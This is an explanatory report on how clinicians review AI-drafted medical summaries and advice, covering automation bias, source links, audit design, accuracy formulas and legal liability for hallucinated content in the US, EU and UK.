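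*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* likewise points out that people who settle disagreements over eye photographs can correct an AI's errors only when the human readers did not make the same errors.

In Qazi's trial, GPT-5.1 generated the advice and was also one of the three models that rated it. In a hypothetical case, the benchmark accuracy is 85%, and a wrong recommendation is rated 80% by each of the other two models and 100% by GPT-5.1. The average is about 87%, which is above the benchmark, and the light is orange. Without GPT-5.1's rating, the average would be 80%, which is below the benchmark, and the light would be red.

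The trial probably understates this problem because researchers planted the errors, and GPT-5.1 may be much less likely to detect errors it made itself. A test using the model's own errors would be more informative.

A model that checks a summary can have the same gaps as the model that wrote it, both in its knowledge and in its input. If the record software never passes on a potassium value, a checker that reads the same selection of notes cannot detect that the value is missing.

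Automated checkers can also raise false alarms. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 at Duke University's health system to check an AI tool's answers against patients' charts. GPT-4.1 flagged 17 of the 187 claims in five answers as unsupported. People who reviewed every claim found that the chart supported 11 of the 17, two more were true but lacked a proper citation, and only four were factual errors. The checker missed no unsupported claims.

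### Links from each statement to its source

Linking a statement to its source passage makes it less work to check and leaves the conclusion to the clinician. Duke's Scout (not the Llama-4 Scout model in the CORA study) searches a patient's whole record, answers a question or fills in a template, and attaches a citation to every claim. For claims drawn from notes, it shows the relevant passage.

Gao and colleagues tested Scout with 20 physicians, nurses and other staff in seven specialties. Each completed ten realistic tasks, such as preparing a case for a tumor board, a meeting where specialists plan a patient's cancer treatment. They did five with Scout and five with the record alone, in random order. The study excluded anyone who knew the selected patients, so participants were like clinicians who first learn about a patient from the summary. The researchers told them to verify Scout's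 work.

| Outcome | Record alone | With Scout | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time per task | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes | 37.6% less (31.1 to 43.5%) |
| Perceived workload, 0 to 100 | 32.8 | 24.1 | −8.7 (−12.0 to −5.5) |
| Accuracy, 0 to 10 | | | +0.20 (−0.20 to 0.61) |
| Completeness, 0 to 10 | | | +0.84 (0.44 to 1.24) |
| Relevance, 0 to 10 | | | +0.05 (−0.33 to 0.43) |

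The times include waiting for Scout to answer, so a tool with links can save time even when its users are told to check it. The results were also at least about as good. The senior physicians who had written the tasks scored the results without knowing which participants had used Scout.

The trial provides less evidence about the links themselves. No group used Scout without links, so the time saved may have come entirely from the search. Nobody planted errors in Scout's answers either, so the trial did not measure how often participants caught errors. Participants rated their own performance slightly worse with Scout, which Gao and colleagues attribute partly to uncertainty about checking an unfamiliar tool.

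Every fact in NYU Langone's AI summaries now links to the original note, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The hospital added the links after its pilot, in which edited AI drafts kept more errors than edited physician drafts. It also planned a randomized trial that would give the summary tool to some clinicians and not to others. That trial would show whether the tool as a whole improves notes and saves time, but measuring the effect of the links would require a third group that uses the tool without them.

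Links from a summary's statements to the source record help most with hallucinations. If the summary gives a temperature that nobody recorded, the link leads nowhere or to a passage without the number, and the reader can see the problem in seconds. An omitted fact has no link because the summary has no statement about it. A reader who follows links also goes straight to the cited passages and may see less of the surrounding record, where they might have come across the missing fact.

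Scout's users produced more complete answers than people working from the record alone, probably because software searching a whole chart finds things that a person with ten minutes does not. But this does not make users any better at noticing what the search missed.

A link can also lead to a real but outdated passage. Gao's team checked Scout's answers by hand and found that one of the two main kinds of error was relying on an old finding that a newer document contradicted. In the earlier warfarin example, the link might open a medicines list from before the patient's bleed. The GP would find warfarin on it and accept the mistake with more confidence, much as the physicians in the CORA study gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one. Showing the date beside each link, and any later note that mentions the same drug, would reduce this risk.

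### Recording one's own assessment first

Clinicians can commit to their own view before seeing the AI's, so that the AI cannot anchor their initial view and any later change is visible. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, lists this kind of independent first read among the designs that researchers have commonly tested.

Everett and colleagues ran the best trial of whether physicians should answer before or after seeing AI advice. It used diagnostic advice from GPT-4 and found no significant difference in overall scores between the two orders. Physicians who answered first took 688 seconds per case, against 631 for those who saw the advice first. That difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

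Having physicians make a diagnosis before they see the AI's may not keep them independent once they see it. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five specialists worked this way, while three other specialists and three residents used the AI throughout. Accuracy improved by similar amounts in both groups, but the physicians who answered first ended up closer to the AI. The groups were small and only one included residents, so the difference may have come from the participants rather than the order.

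The opposite problem, refusing good advice, appears in a much larger body of data. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. Four datasets were on skin cancer or colonoscopy, and the rest were on non-medical tasks such as spotting fake videos. When the AI contradicted people's judgment, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and resisted it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. The AI disagreed with people and was right in 21% of all cases, and it disagreed and was wrong in 13%. People therefore lost about 14 correct answers per 100 cases by refusing good advice, and two or three by accepting bad advice.

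The clinician's view can also bias the AI. The instructions for Everett's system had it ask physicians for their assessments before starting its supposedly independent analysis, so the model could easily anchor on them. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests documenting both judgments before either side sees the other's, but offers this as a hypothesis it did not test. Software could easily do this by running the model on the case before accepting the clinician's answer.

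The equivalent for an AI summary would be for the clinician to write down the patient's main problems, medicine changes and follow-up before opening the draft. None of these studies tried this. Unlike links, the list could help the clinician notice omissions, because it would give them facts to look for. Writing it might take a ward doctor who knows the patient a minute or two, but a locum who has never met the patient would have nothing to write.

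### Showing disagreements and bringing in a second person

The synthesis in Everett's system shows physicians where they and the AI disagree. Physicians did better with the system than with conventional resources, whereas an earlier trial with the same cases and an unmodified GPT-4 found no significant gain. The synthesis may have helped, but no group used the customized system without it. Participants in the earlier trial also had less experience with generative AI, which 32% were using for the first time, compared with 8% in Everett's trial.

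Another approach, which Berger and colleagues call a hybrid confirmation tree, brings in a second person when the clinician disagrees with the AI. It resembles Kempt and Nagel's second-opinion rule, except that the second person's independent judgment is final. In simulations that recombined judgments people had already made without AI, this approach outperformed giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

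The method needed a second person in 22 to 49% of cases. It did better than ordinary advice overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the method did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI and rejected its wrong answer only 47% of the time.

A summary contains dozens of statements, so asking a second doctor to settle each dispute would be impractical. Software could instead generate two summaries and mark where they differ. Judging by Mount Sinai's tool, differences would not be rare. The software would not mark an error that appeared in both summaries.

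### Explanations of AI output

Experiments on diagnosis give little support for the idea that explanations help clinicians see whether an AI reached its answer for a good reason. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour's team in which a systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also cites work by Umerenkov's team in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the displayed diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

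Berger and colleagues looked at 16 sets of results in which the AI explained its answers and found that the explanations did not consistently improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad. Dermatologists in one of the datasets did no better when the AI explained its advice than when it didn't. Vicente and Matute report that in the wider literature, some studies find that explanations help and others find that they increase over-reliance.

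A language model generates both its answer and the explanation for it, and the explanation can be just as fluent when it is wrong. It also takes time to read. A link to a clinical note is more useful for checking a summary because the model did not write the note.

### Comparing the raw draft with the signed text

An audit shows a hospital whether its review works, but it doesn't help a patient whose summary already contains an error. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as corrections. To audit summaries, the hospital has to keep the unedited AI draft and compare it with the patient's record and the signed version.

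In the trial of children's emergency discharges, clinicians left most wrongly expanded abbreviations in place, which shows that measuring the errors reviewers miss is feasible. A hospital that found the same pattern could give the model a list of local abbreviations instead of asking clinicians to read more carefully. These studies did not test whether showing clinicians the errors they missed would make them better reviewers.

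The main drawback is the time auditors need. To estimate a catch rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points, a hospital needs about 96 errors. If one draft in ten contains a serious error and each comparison takes ten minutes, auditors would have to check 960 drafts, which would take 160 hours. An automated checker could reduce this work. In the Duke sample, people would have had to examine only the 17 flagged claims out of 187, and false alarms would have wasted an auditor's time without distracting a clinician. However, five answers are too few to show that the checker rarely misses anything, and auditors would still have to search separately for omissions.

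At Duke, clinicians review the tool's output for each new use. The reviewed cases are added to a reference set that the team can rerun whenever the model or prompt changes.

### Matching the workflow to relative accuracy

The best workflow depends partly on whether the clinician or the AI is more accurate. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments described by epocrates, pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) covered 8,723 readings in six clinical settings. In every setting, clinicians assisted by AI did better than clinicians alone and worse than the AI alone. The two findings are compatible if "worsened" means worse than the model would have done alone.

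Berger and colleagues give formulas that make the comparison concrete. Let *h* be the clinician's accuracy alone and *a* the AI's. Using relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), and assuming that errors are independent, the expected accuracies are

with AI advice = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*) × RSR + (1 − *h*)*a* × RAIR

with a second clinician as tiebreaker = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*)*a* × *h*

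In both formulas, the first term covers cases where the clinician and the AI are both right, the second those where only the clinician is right, and the third those where only the AI is right. The table applies the formulas using the CORA physicians' reliance rates, a RAIR of 64% and an RSR of 65%. The first row uses that study's accuracies, and the other two rows use invented ones.

| Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI advice | Second clinician breaks ties |
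| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70.8% | 87.5% | 84.1% | 86.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 84.6% | 89.6% |
| 85% | 70% | 82.8% | 90.1% |

In the last row, advice from a weaker AI makes the clinician less accurate than working alone, so the hospital would do better to switch the advice off or pay for a second opinion. The estimates in the last column are too optimistic, because clinicians tend to make mistakes on the same cases as each other and the AI. Even in the CORA study, actual accuracy with advice was 82.6%, slightly below the formula's 84.1%.

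A hospital can also vary the workflow from case to case. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's help only when they are unsure. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that his team's study of 227 radiologists found no average benefit from AI assistance. Help worked best when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice made performance worse. The proposal is safe only if the AI's confidence reliably reflects its accuracy, because nobody would check the cases it reads confidently.

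To apply any of this to diagnostic advice, a hospital would need to measure the accuracy of its clinicians alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same local cases. It would also need to measure relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), and count how often clinicians and the AI make the same mistake.

A hospital can test whether review works by counting the errors in clinicians' own summaries, unedited AI drafts and reviewed drafts for the same patients, and recording how long each took. It should weight errors by potential harm and count hallucinations separately from omissions, because the workflow that best reduces one may not best reduce the other. For instance, if AI drafts contain fewer omissions but more hallucinations than clinicians' own summaries, the hospital could have reviewers concentrate on verifying what the draft contains and discourage them from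 cutting material to save space.

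## Who is legally liable for an error in an AI summary

No published judgment appears to settle who is liable when a clinician misses a hallucination in an AI-drafted summary, signs it, and a patient is harmed. The closest appellate decision, from Alabama, concerns heart-screening software. For now, liability depends on general rules of negligence, product liability and contract, most of which predate language models.

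### An invented allergy

Suppose a model drafts a discharge summary for a 58-year-old man and includes a past severe reaction to penicillin. According to his notes, his daughter had the reaction, not him. His physician signs the summary. A month later he arrives at another hospital with a staphylococcal infection in his blood, too confused to answer questions. The emergency doctor reads about the allergy and withholds the penicillin-type antibiotic that works best against this infection. The substitute works less well, and the infection destroys a heart valve.

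He could sue the physician who signed, the hospital that deployed the tool, the vendor, the emergency doctor, or all of them at once.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a patient must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and thereby caused an injury that the law compensates. Physicians owe a duty to their own patients, so a dispute with the signing physician would be about the standard of care and causation.

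Courts compare a physician's conduct with what a reasonably competent physician would have done in the same circumstances, and they usually rely on expert witnesses from the same field to establish that standard. In England, a physician generally escapes liability if a responsible body of colleagues would have acted the same way, unless the court finds that practice illogical. US states differ in how much weight they give to customary practice.

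Using AI does not lower the standard of care. A physician who signs a summary adopts its statements. If the summary misstates a severe penicillin allergy, an expert would struggle to defend signing it without checking the allergy list in the record, because the allergy is important and the check is quick. It would be easier to defend failing to notice that the summary omitted a fact from one of 300 notes, because competent physicians do not read 300 notes before signing a discharge summary.

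The evidence that reviewers miss many errors could help either side. If most physicians miss a certain kind of error in a draft, the defense can argue that missing it is ordinary human performance, not negligence. The patient's lawyer can answer that a common lapse can still be negligent, and can use the same evidence to argue that the hospital was wrong to rely on physician review as a safeguard.

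The hospital is usually liable for the negligence of physicians it employs. But many US hospital physicians are independent contractors, so the patient might have to show that the hospital itself was negligent, for example by buying the tool without testing it, ignoring reports of invented allergies, or assigning too many discharges for anyone to check the summaries. An internal audit showing that reviewers missed most errors of this kind would be strong evidence if the hospital had then done nothing. Hospitals therefore have a reason to act on their audits, but the risk of creating such evidence could unfortunately discourage them from running any.

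Causation may be the hardest thing for the patient to prove. Suppose the infection destroys a valve in 20% of patients who get the best antibiotic and 30% of those who get the substitute. Of every 30 patients who lose a valve on the substitute, 20 would have lost it anyway, so the chance that the false allergy caused this man's injury is one in three. A patient must usually show that the error more likely than not caused the harm, and this man could not do so even if everyone agreed that the physician was careless. Some US states compensate patients for a lost chance of a better outcome, but English courts have generally refused to do so in medical cases.

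The emergency doctor has a better defense than the physician who signed the summary. Relying on a colleague's signed summary is reasonable when the patient cannot speak and treatment is urgent. It becomes less reasonable by the next morning, when the doctor could have called the family or the first hospital. If the doctor made neither call, a court might hold both physicians responsible.

An error in London shows that a hallucination can affect a patient's care without producing much of a legal claim. According to rationals, a Substack newsletter, a healthy man in his twenties was invited to diabetic eye screening in 2025 after an AI summary by Anima Health's tool Annie wrongly listed him as having type 2 diabetes and probable angina and taking several medicines. The summary cited "Health Hospital" in "Health City" as the source. He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. The National Health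 Service (NHS) called it a one-off human error, saying that a member of staff had spotted problems in the draft, become distracted, and saved the original instead of the corrected version.

A lawyer could easily argue that filing the uncorrected version was careless. But the man noticed something was wrong, a nurse went through his notes with him, and he seems to have suffered only brief worry. Negligence law compensates for injury, so errors that someone catches in time rarely reach court. This is one reason there could be many hallucinations in medical records but hardly any judgments about them.

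### Product liability and the learned intermediary

In a product liability claim, the patient argues that the tool was defective. Under strict liability, the patient does not have to prove that the vendor was careless. US law recognizes defects in manufacturing, in design, and in instructions or warnings. A hallucination does not fit well as a manufacturing defect, because a model can produce false statements even when it is working as designed.

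A design claim is more promising. In many states the patient would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This is plausible for an allergy error, because the vendor could have made the software copy allergies from the record's coded list instead of generating them with a model. It would be much harder to describe an alternative that prevents every omission.

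To bring a product liability claim, the patient must first persuade the court that the software is a product. US courts have often treated software as a service, and the content of a text as information to which strict liability does not apply. Some courts are moving away from this approach. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the companion chatbot Character.AI proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. An AI summary is hard to classify under this distinction because the defect is in the software but the harm comes from what the summary says.

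The vendor would probably also invoke the learned-intermediary doctrine, which courts developed for prescription drugs and medical devices. Under this doctrine, a manufacturer generally fulfills its duty to warn by warning the physician, who then decides what is right for the patient. The vendor could argue that it fulfilled this duty by telling physicians that they must review drafts, which may contain errors.

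That defense applies only to claims about warnings, not design, and it works only if the warning was adequate. A notice that drafts "may contain errors" gives a physician little help in deciding which statements to check, and a vendor that knew its model confused patients with their relatives might have had to disclose that. The doctrine also assumes that the physician can exercise independent judgment, as when weighing a drug's known risk against the patient's condition. The false allergy involves no such weighing, because the physician won't know it is false without checking the source. It isn't settled whether courts will extend the doctrine to AI summaries.

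### The Alabama case and contract terms

Vendors' contracts with hospitals commonly state that the clinician makes the final decision. *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.*, a wrongful-death case decided by the Alabama Supreme Court in May 2023, shows the effect such a clause can have (opinion available on Justia).

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, a few months after his father died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic licensed a heart-screening program from HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to Texas, where HeartWise employees entered them into the company's software, which generated a report marking results as normal or abnormal. No independent doctor reviewed the report before it went back to the clinic.

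The report listed Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. One of the clinic's doctors reviewed the report but testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner told him, in effect, that he had a clean bill of health. Less than three weeks later, he collapsed and died of an abnormal heart rhythm caused by a different inherited heart condition.

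His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial. The Supreme Court upheld that ruling on the negligence allegations against HeartWise, for several reasons. Under the license, HeartWise supplied the software, entered the data and returned the report, while the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". Her complaint was mostly about interpreting tests, diagnosing and referring, which were the doctors' responsibilities.

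The court accepted that a material mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient. It said HeartWise would have been responsible for entering data wrongly or using inaccurate protocols in the software. But the widow had not alleged either mistake and had no evidence of them, and she had not alleged negligent design. Her own cardiology expert said he was not criticizing HeartWise. He blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a program built for people in their fifties. Finally, her allegations concerned medical care, which falls under Alabama's malpractice statute, but she had conceded that the statute did not apply to HeartWise.

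*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) attributes the outcome to the licensing agreement alone. The agreement mattered, but the widow might have had a viable negligence claim if she had alleged and proved that the software's protocols were wrong.

The court revived the fraud allegations against HeartWise, because the family had looked at its website before the visit and a jury could find that Sampson had relied on its claims. One justice dissented on this point, noting that Sampson had written "Sister" on the clinic's form when asked how he had heard about it. The court also revived the negligence allegations against the clinic and its doctors, because they had never asked the trial court to dismiss those allegations. It therefore did not decide whether the doctors had been negligent or whether HeartWise's advertising was false.

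The man with the invented allergy would have a stronger negligence claim against his vendor than Sampson's widow had against HeartWise. He would argue that the report itself was false, which is closer to an inaccurate protocol than to a doctor's misreading of a correct result. The vendor would reply that its contract made the hospital responsible for catching false statements. Alabama's ruling allows both arguments and binds only Alabama courts.

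A contract between a vendor and a hospital mainly determines how they split the cost of a patient's claim, and the patient can normally still sue either of them. If the hospital pays the patient $2 million and its contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fee of $300,000, the hospital bears at least $1.7 million, however bad the software was. Some contracts also require the hospital to cover the vendor's losses from patients' claims. A clause giving the clinician the final decision helps the vendor argue that its own duty was narrow, but it does not make the clinician better at finding errors.

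### Claims about hallucination rates

HeartWise's remaining exposure came from its advertising, and the best-known legal action over AI summaries was also about advertising. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*). According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used the company's software, which drafts clinical summaries inside the medical record, and the company had recently reported generating more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries.

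Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same limit. The attorney general alleged that these figures were probably inaccurate and that advertising them may have violated the state's deceptive trade practices law.

Such a figure means little unless it is defined as a rate per summary or per statement. Across 5.4 million summaries, one in 100,000 would be 54 severe hallucinations if measured per summary, but about 3,240 if measured per statement, assuming about 60 statements per summary as in the Mount Sinai evaluation. The rate would also be very hard to verify. Even if auditors found no severe hallucinations, they would have to check about 300,000 items to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000.

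The agreement addresses this problem by requiring Pieces to clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have a third party substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces must also tell hospital staff how far they should rely on its products, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*. The agreement lasts five years, though the attorney general can end it earlier.

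Pieces paid nothing under the agreement, and Healthcare Dive reports that the company stressed it was not a financial settlement. Pieces denies wrongdoing and maintains that its stated hallucination rate was accurate. No court ruled on the allegations, and the agreement does not establish that any hallucination harmed a patient, so it is not a precedent on who pays for an injury.

The vendor's advertising could still matter to the man with the invented allergy. If his hospital had told physicians to skim drafts because the vendor advertised almost no serious errors, the hospital could cite those claims in a dispute with the vendor. The claims would also weaken the vendor's argument that it had adequately warned physicians to check the drafts. The patient's own claim for misrepresentation would be weaker than the Sampson family's because, unlike them, he never saw the advertising.

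### When US law treats a summary tool as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. In January 2026 it revised its guidance on which clinical decision support software falls outside that definition. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyze medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as notes and single test results. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

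The guidance lists "patient data reports and summaries (e.g., discharge papers)" among the kinds of output that can meet the third criterion, so a tool that drafts discharge summaries from written notes will usually fall outside device regulation if it also meets the other criteria. The examples under that heading are limited to software that recommends assessments before discharge and software that gathers possible care instructions for a clinician to assemble. Neither clearly describes a model that writes an account of an entire hospital stay.

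The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that summarizes a radiologist's written findings and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation based on guidelines, if a professional reviews, revises and finalizes the output. Software that analyzes the image itself remains a device. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) presents the summary example as a long-awaited signal about documentation tools.

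The fourth criterion is the most relevant to automation bias, and the FDA cites that bias in explaining it. The agency reasons that people in urgent situations have too little time to consider other information, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the criterion and remains a device. A model that is not a device when it drafts a discharge summary could therefore be one when a vendor sells it to guide immediate treatment in an emergency department.

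This criterion requires only that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, whether or not they do. The experiments on verification effort suggest that people skip checks even without a deadline, so a tool can meet the FDA's criterion even if its reviewers miss most of its errors. The guidance recommends telling users about missing or unexpected input data, which would help with a tool that never receives laboratory results. But the guidance is not binding, and vendors may meet the criterion in other ways.

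If a tool falls outside the device definition, the FDA does not check its accuracy before hospitals use it, but its vendor can still be sued. In one respect the vendor is more exposed to lawsuits, because federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have gone through the FDA's most demanding approval process, and the vendor of a tool that never went through it cannot use that defense.

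The FDA is also considering how to regulate generative AI that does count as a device. It released a discussion paper in August 2026 and took comments until October 19. The paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*).

### Fewer disclosures from record-software companies

Another federal body, the health IT office (ONC), certifies electronic record software. In December 2025 it proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revising seven. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, one revision would remove the requirement for AI "model cards", which give clinicians information on how a developer designed, trained and tested a decision-support tool.

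The final rule, published on October 28, 2026, is narrower. It removes 14 criteria, revises seven and keeps 39, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). It takes effect on December 28, with some provisions following on January 1, 2027. The requirements it removes include the model card and a requirement that developers manage the risks of predictive decision-support tools.

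Neither requirement amounted to approval of AI summaries. In May 2026, before the final rule, the safety researcher Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health told HealthDay (2026) that no federal safeguard existed to vet AI note-taking software. The administration argued for dropping model cards partly on the grounds that few clinicians had used them.

Their removal could still affect a lawsuit. A hospital that wants to know how a vendor tested its tool will increasingly have to negotiate for those details, and a small practice has little bargaining power. Without them, it may be harder to show that the hospital should have known about a weakness, or that the vendor disclosed one. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) points out that developers remain subject to customer contracts, nondiscrimination law and, where it applies, FDA regulation.

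### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, which settles a question that US courts struggle with. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. The 1985 directive still applies to earlier products.

In the allergy case, the patient would have to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused his injury, but not that the vendor was careless. The directive makes his case easier to prove. A court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the vendor refuses. It can also presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that his explanation is likely.

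Under two other provisions, a vendor cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, and its liability to that person is not reduced if someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. The vendor may later seek a contribution from whoever made the mistake. So if a court found the tool defective, the physician's failure to catch the allergy would not reduce what the vendor owed the patient.

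The vendor's best argument would be that the tool was not defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its presentation and foreseeable use. The vendor could argue that nobody is entitled to expect a draft labeled "review before signing" to be free of errors. The patient could reply that it is foreseeable that hurried physicians will use the tool by signing its drafts without checking them. Courts have not yet decided between these arguments.

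The EU's AI Act is a safety law and does not itself entitle a patient to damages. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias. Breaching a mandatory safety requirement like this can support a presumption of defect under the Product Liability Directive.

But many summary tools may never be high-risk under the Act. The category covers AI in medical devices that need an outside conformity assessment and some other uses, such as emergency triage. A tool that only drafts notes may fall under neither. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2027 as the start date for the medical device duties, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028. Under either date, a hospital signing AI summaries in December 2026 cannot yet rely on its vendor having met those duties.

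### The United Kingdom

The UK does not have to adopt the new directive because it has left the EU. Its strict-liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, predates this kind of software by decades. According to rationals, a June 2026 paper by the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors, found that the law does not clearly treat AI systems as products. An injured patient would therefore normally bring a negligence claim against the clinician or the NHS.

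If an AI summary in an NHS hospital in England invents an allergy and the patient is harmed as a result, he would usually sue the hospital trust, which is responsible for its employees' negligence. NHS Resolution, the public body that handles such claims, runs the scheme that would pay any damages, and a similar scheme has covered general practices since 2019. The physician who signed the summary would therefore rarely pay damages personally, but an employer or professional regulator could still investigate. Whether the NHS could recover any of the money from the AI vendor would depend largely on the contract.

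NHS England has set rules for note-taking tools but has not created a separate liability regime. Under its 2025 guidance, both the vendor and the deploying organization should assess clinical safety. NHS England also told organizations to stop using tools that did not meet its standards. A hospital that ignored these rules would find it harder to argue that it had acted reasonably.

The 2025 guidance treated a tool that uses generative AI to summarize as likely to be a medical device. But in July 2026, as rationals reports, the UK's medicines regulator published guidance that exempts tools from device regulation if they only transcribe, summarize, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Tools that support diagnosis or treatment, or act without a clinician's review, are still devices. This is close to the FDA's position, and in both countries the exemption depends on a review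 that may not work well.

### What mock jurors thought

Because few cases exist, some researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. These experiments concern AI advice, and none involves a physician who signed a false summary.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave about 2,000 US adults a case in which a patient was harmed after a physician chose a drug dose. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the physician had accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favorably than those who rejected it. When it recommended an unusual dose, participants showed no similar preference for physicians who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose.

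In a later experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked participants about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 73% sided with the patient if the AI had found the bleed, and 50% if the AI had missed it too. For lung cancer, the figures were 79% and 64%. Participants were therefore more likely to side against a radiologist who overruled a correct AI than one who made the same mistake as the AI.

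Real juries hear from experts and opposing lawyers and deliberate together, so these percentages do not predict verdicts. Jurors may also view a false statement in a summary differently from a missed finding on a scan, because the physician who signed the summary listing a false allergy could have looked up the answer, while the radiologist had to interpret an image.

### What colleagues thought

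Peers' opinions matter to a physician's career, and peers also testify in court as expert witnesses on what competent practice is. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to read one of three versions of a case in which a physician recommends a new diabetes medicine. The physician used no AI, used generative AI to verify the decision, or used it as the primary decision-making tool.

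| Mean rating of the physician | No AI | AI to verify | AI as primary tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical skill (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Healthcare experience provided (1 to 5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

The recommendation was the same each time, so the lower ratings reflect the use of AI rather than a worse decision. Clinicians rated the physician's clinical skill nearly a point lower even when the physician used AI only as a check. Yet the same clinicians rated generative AI as somewhat useful for accurate assessment (4.30 out of 7), and more useful if an institution had customized it (4.96).

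The participants were volunteers from an email list of about 4,000, so clinicians with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey took place in August and September 2024, and attitudes may have softened as AI has become more common. Yang and colleagues did not include an injury, ask anyone to assign legal blame, or test AI summaries. A physician who lets software write up a decision they have already made might lose less respect than one who lets it choose the medicine.

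### How expected blame could change the review

A physician who expects blame for overruling the AI has a reason to leave its summary unchanged. Suppose the physician doubts a penicillin allergy listed in the summary but does not have time to check. If they delete it and it is real, the patient may have a severe reaction, and the saved draft will show that the AI had listed it. If they keep it and it is false, the harm may come months later in another hospital, and perhaps nobody will trace it back to the summary.

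Let *p* be the chance that the allergy is real, *D* the blame for deleting a real one and *K* the blame for keeping a false one. A physician who cared only about blame would delete the allergy if *pD* < (1 − *p*)*K*, which is the same as

*p* < *K* / (*K* + *D*)

The same formula gives the best threshold for the patient if *D* and *K* stand for harm instead of blame. If deleting a real allergy does four times as much harm as keeping a false one, deleting is best for the patient whenever the chance that the allergy is real is below 20%. But if deleting a real allergy brings nine times as much blame as keeping a false one, the physician will delete only below 10%. Between 10% and 20%, the physician protects themselves by keeping the allergy listed, although deleting it would be better for the patient.

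Physicians who fear blame for contradicting an AI summary might leave in allergies and diagnoses they don't believe, and these could accumulate in records over time. Auditors would struggle to distinguish this from automation bias, because the signed text would look the same whether the physician trusted the AI or was afraid to contradict it. Training physicians to be more skeptical would not reduce their fear of blame.

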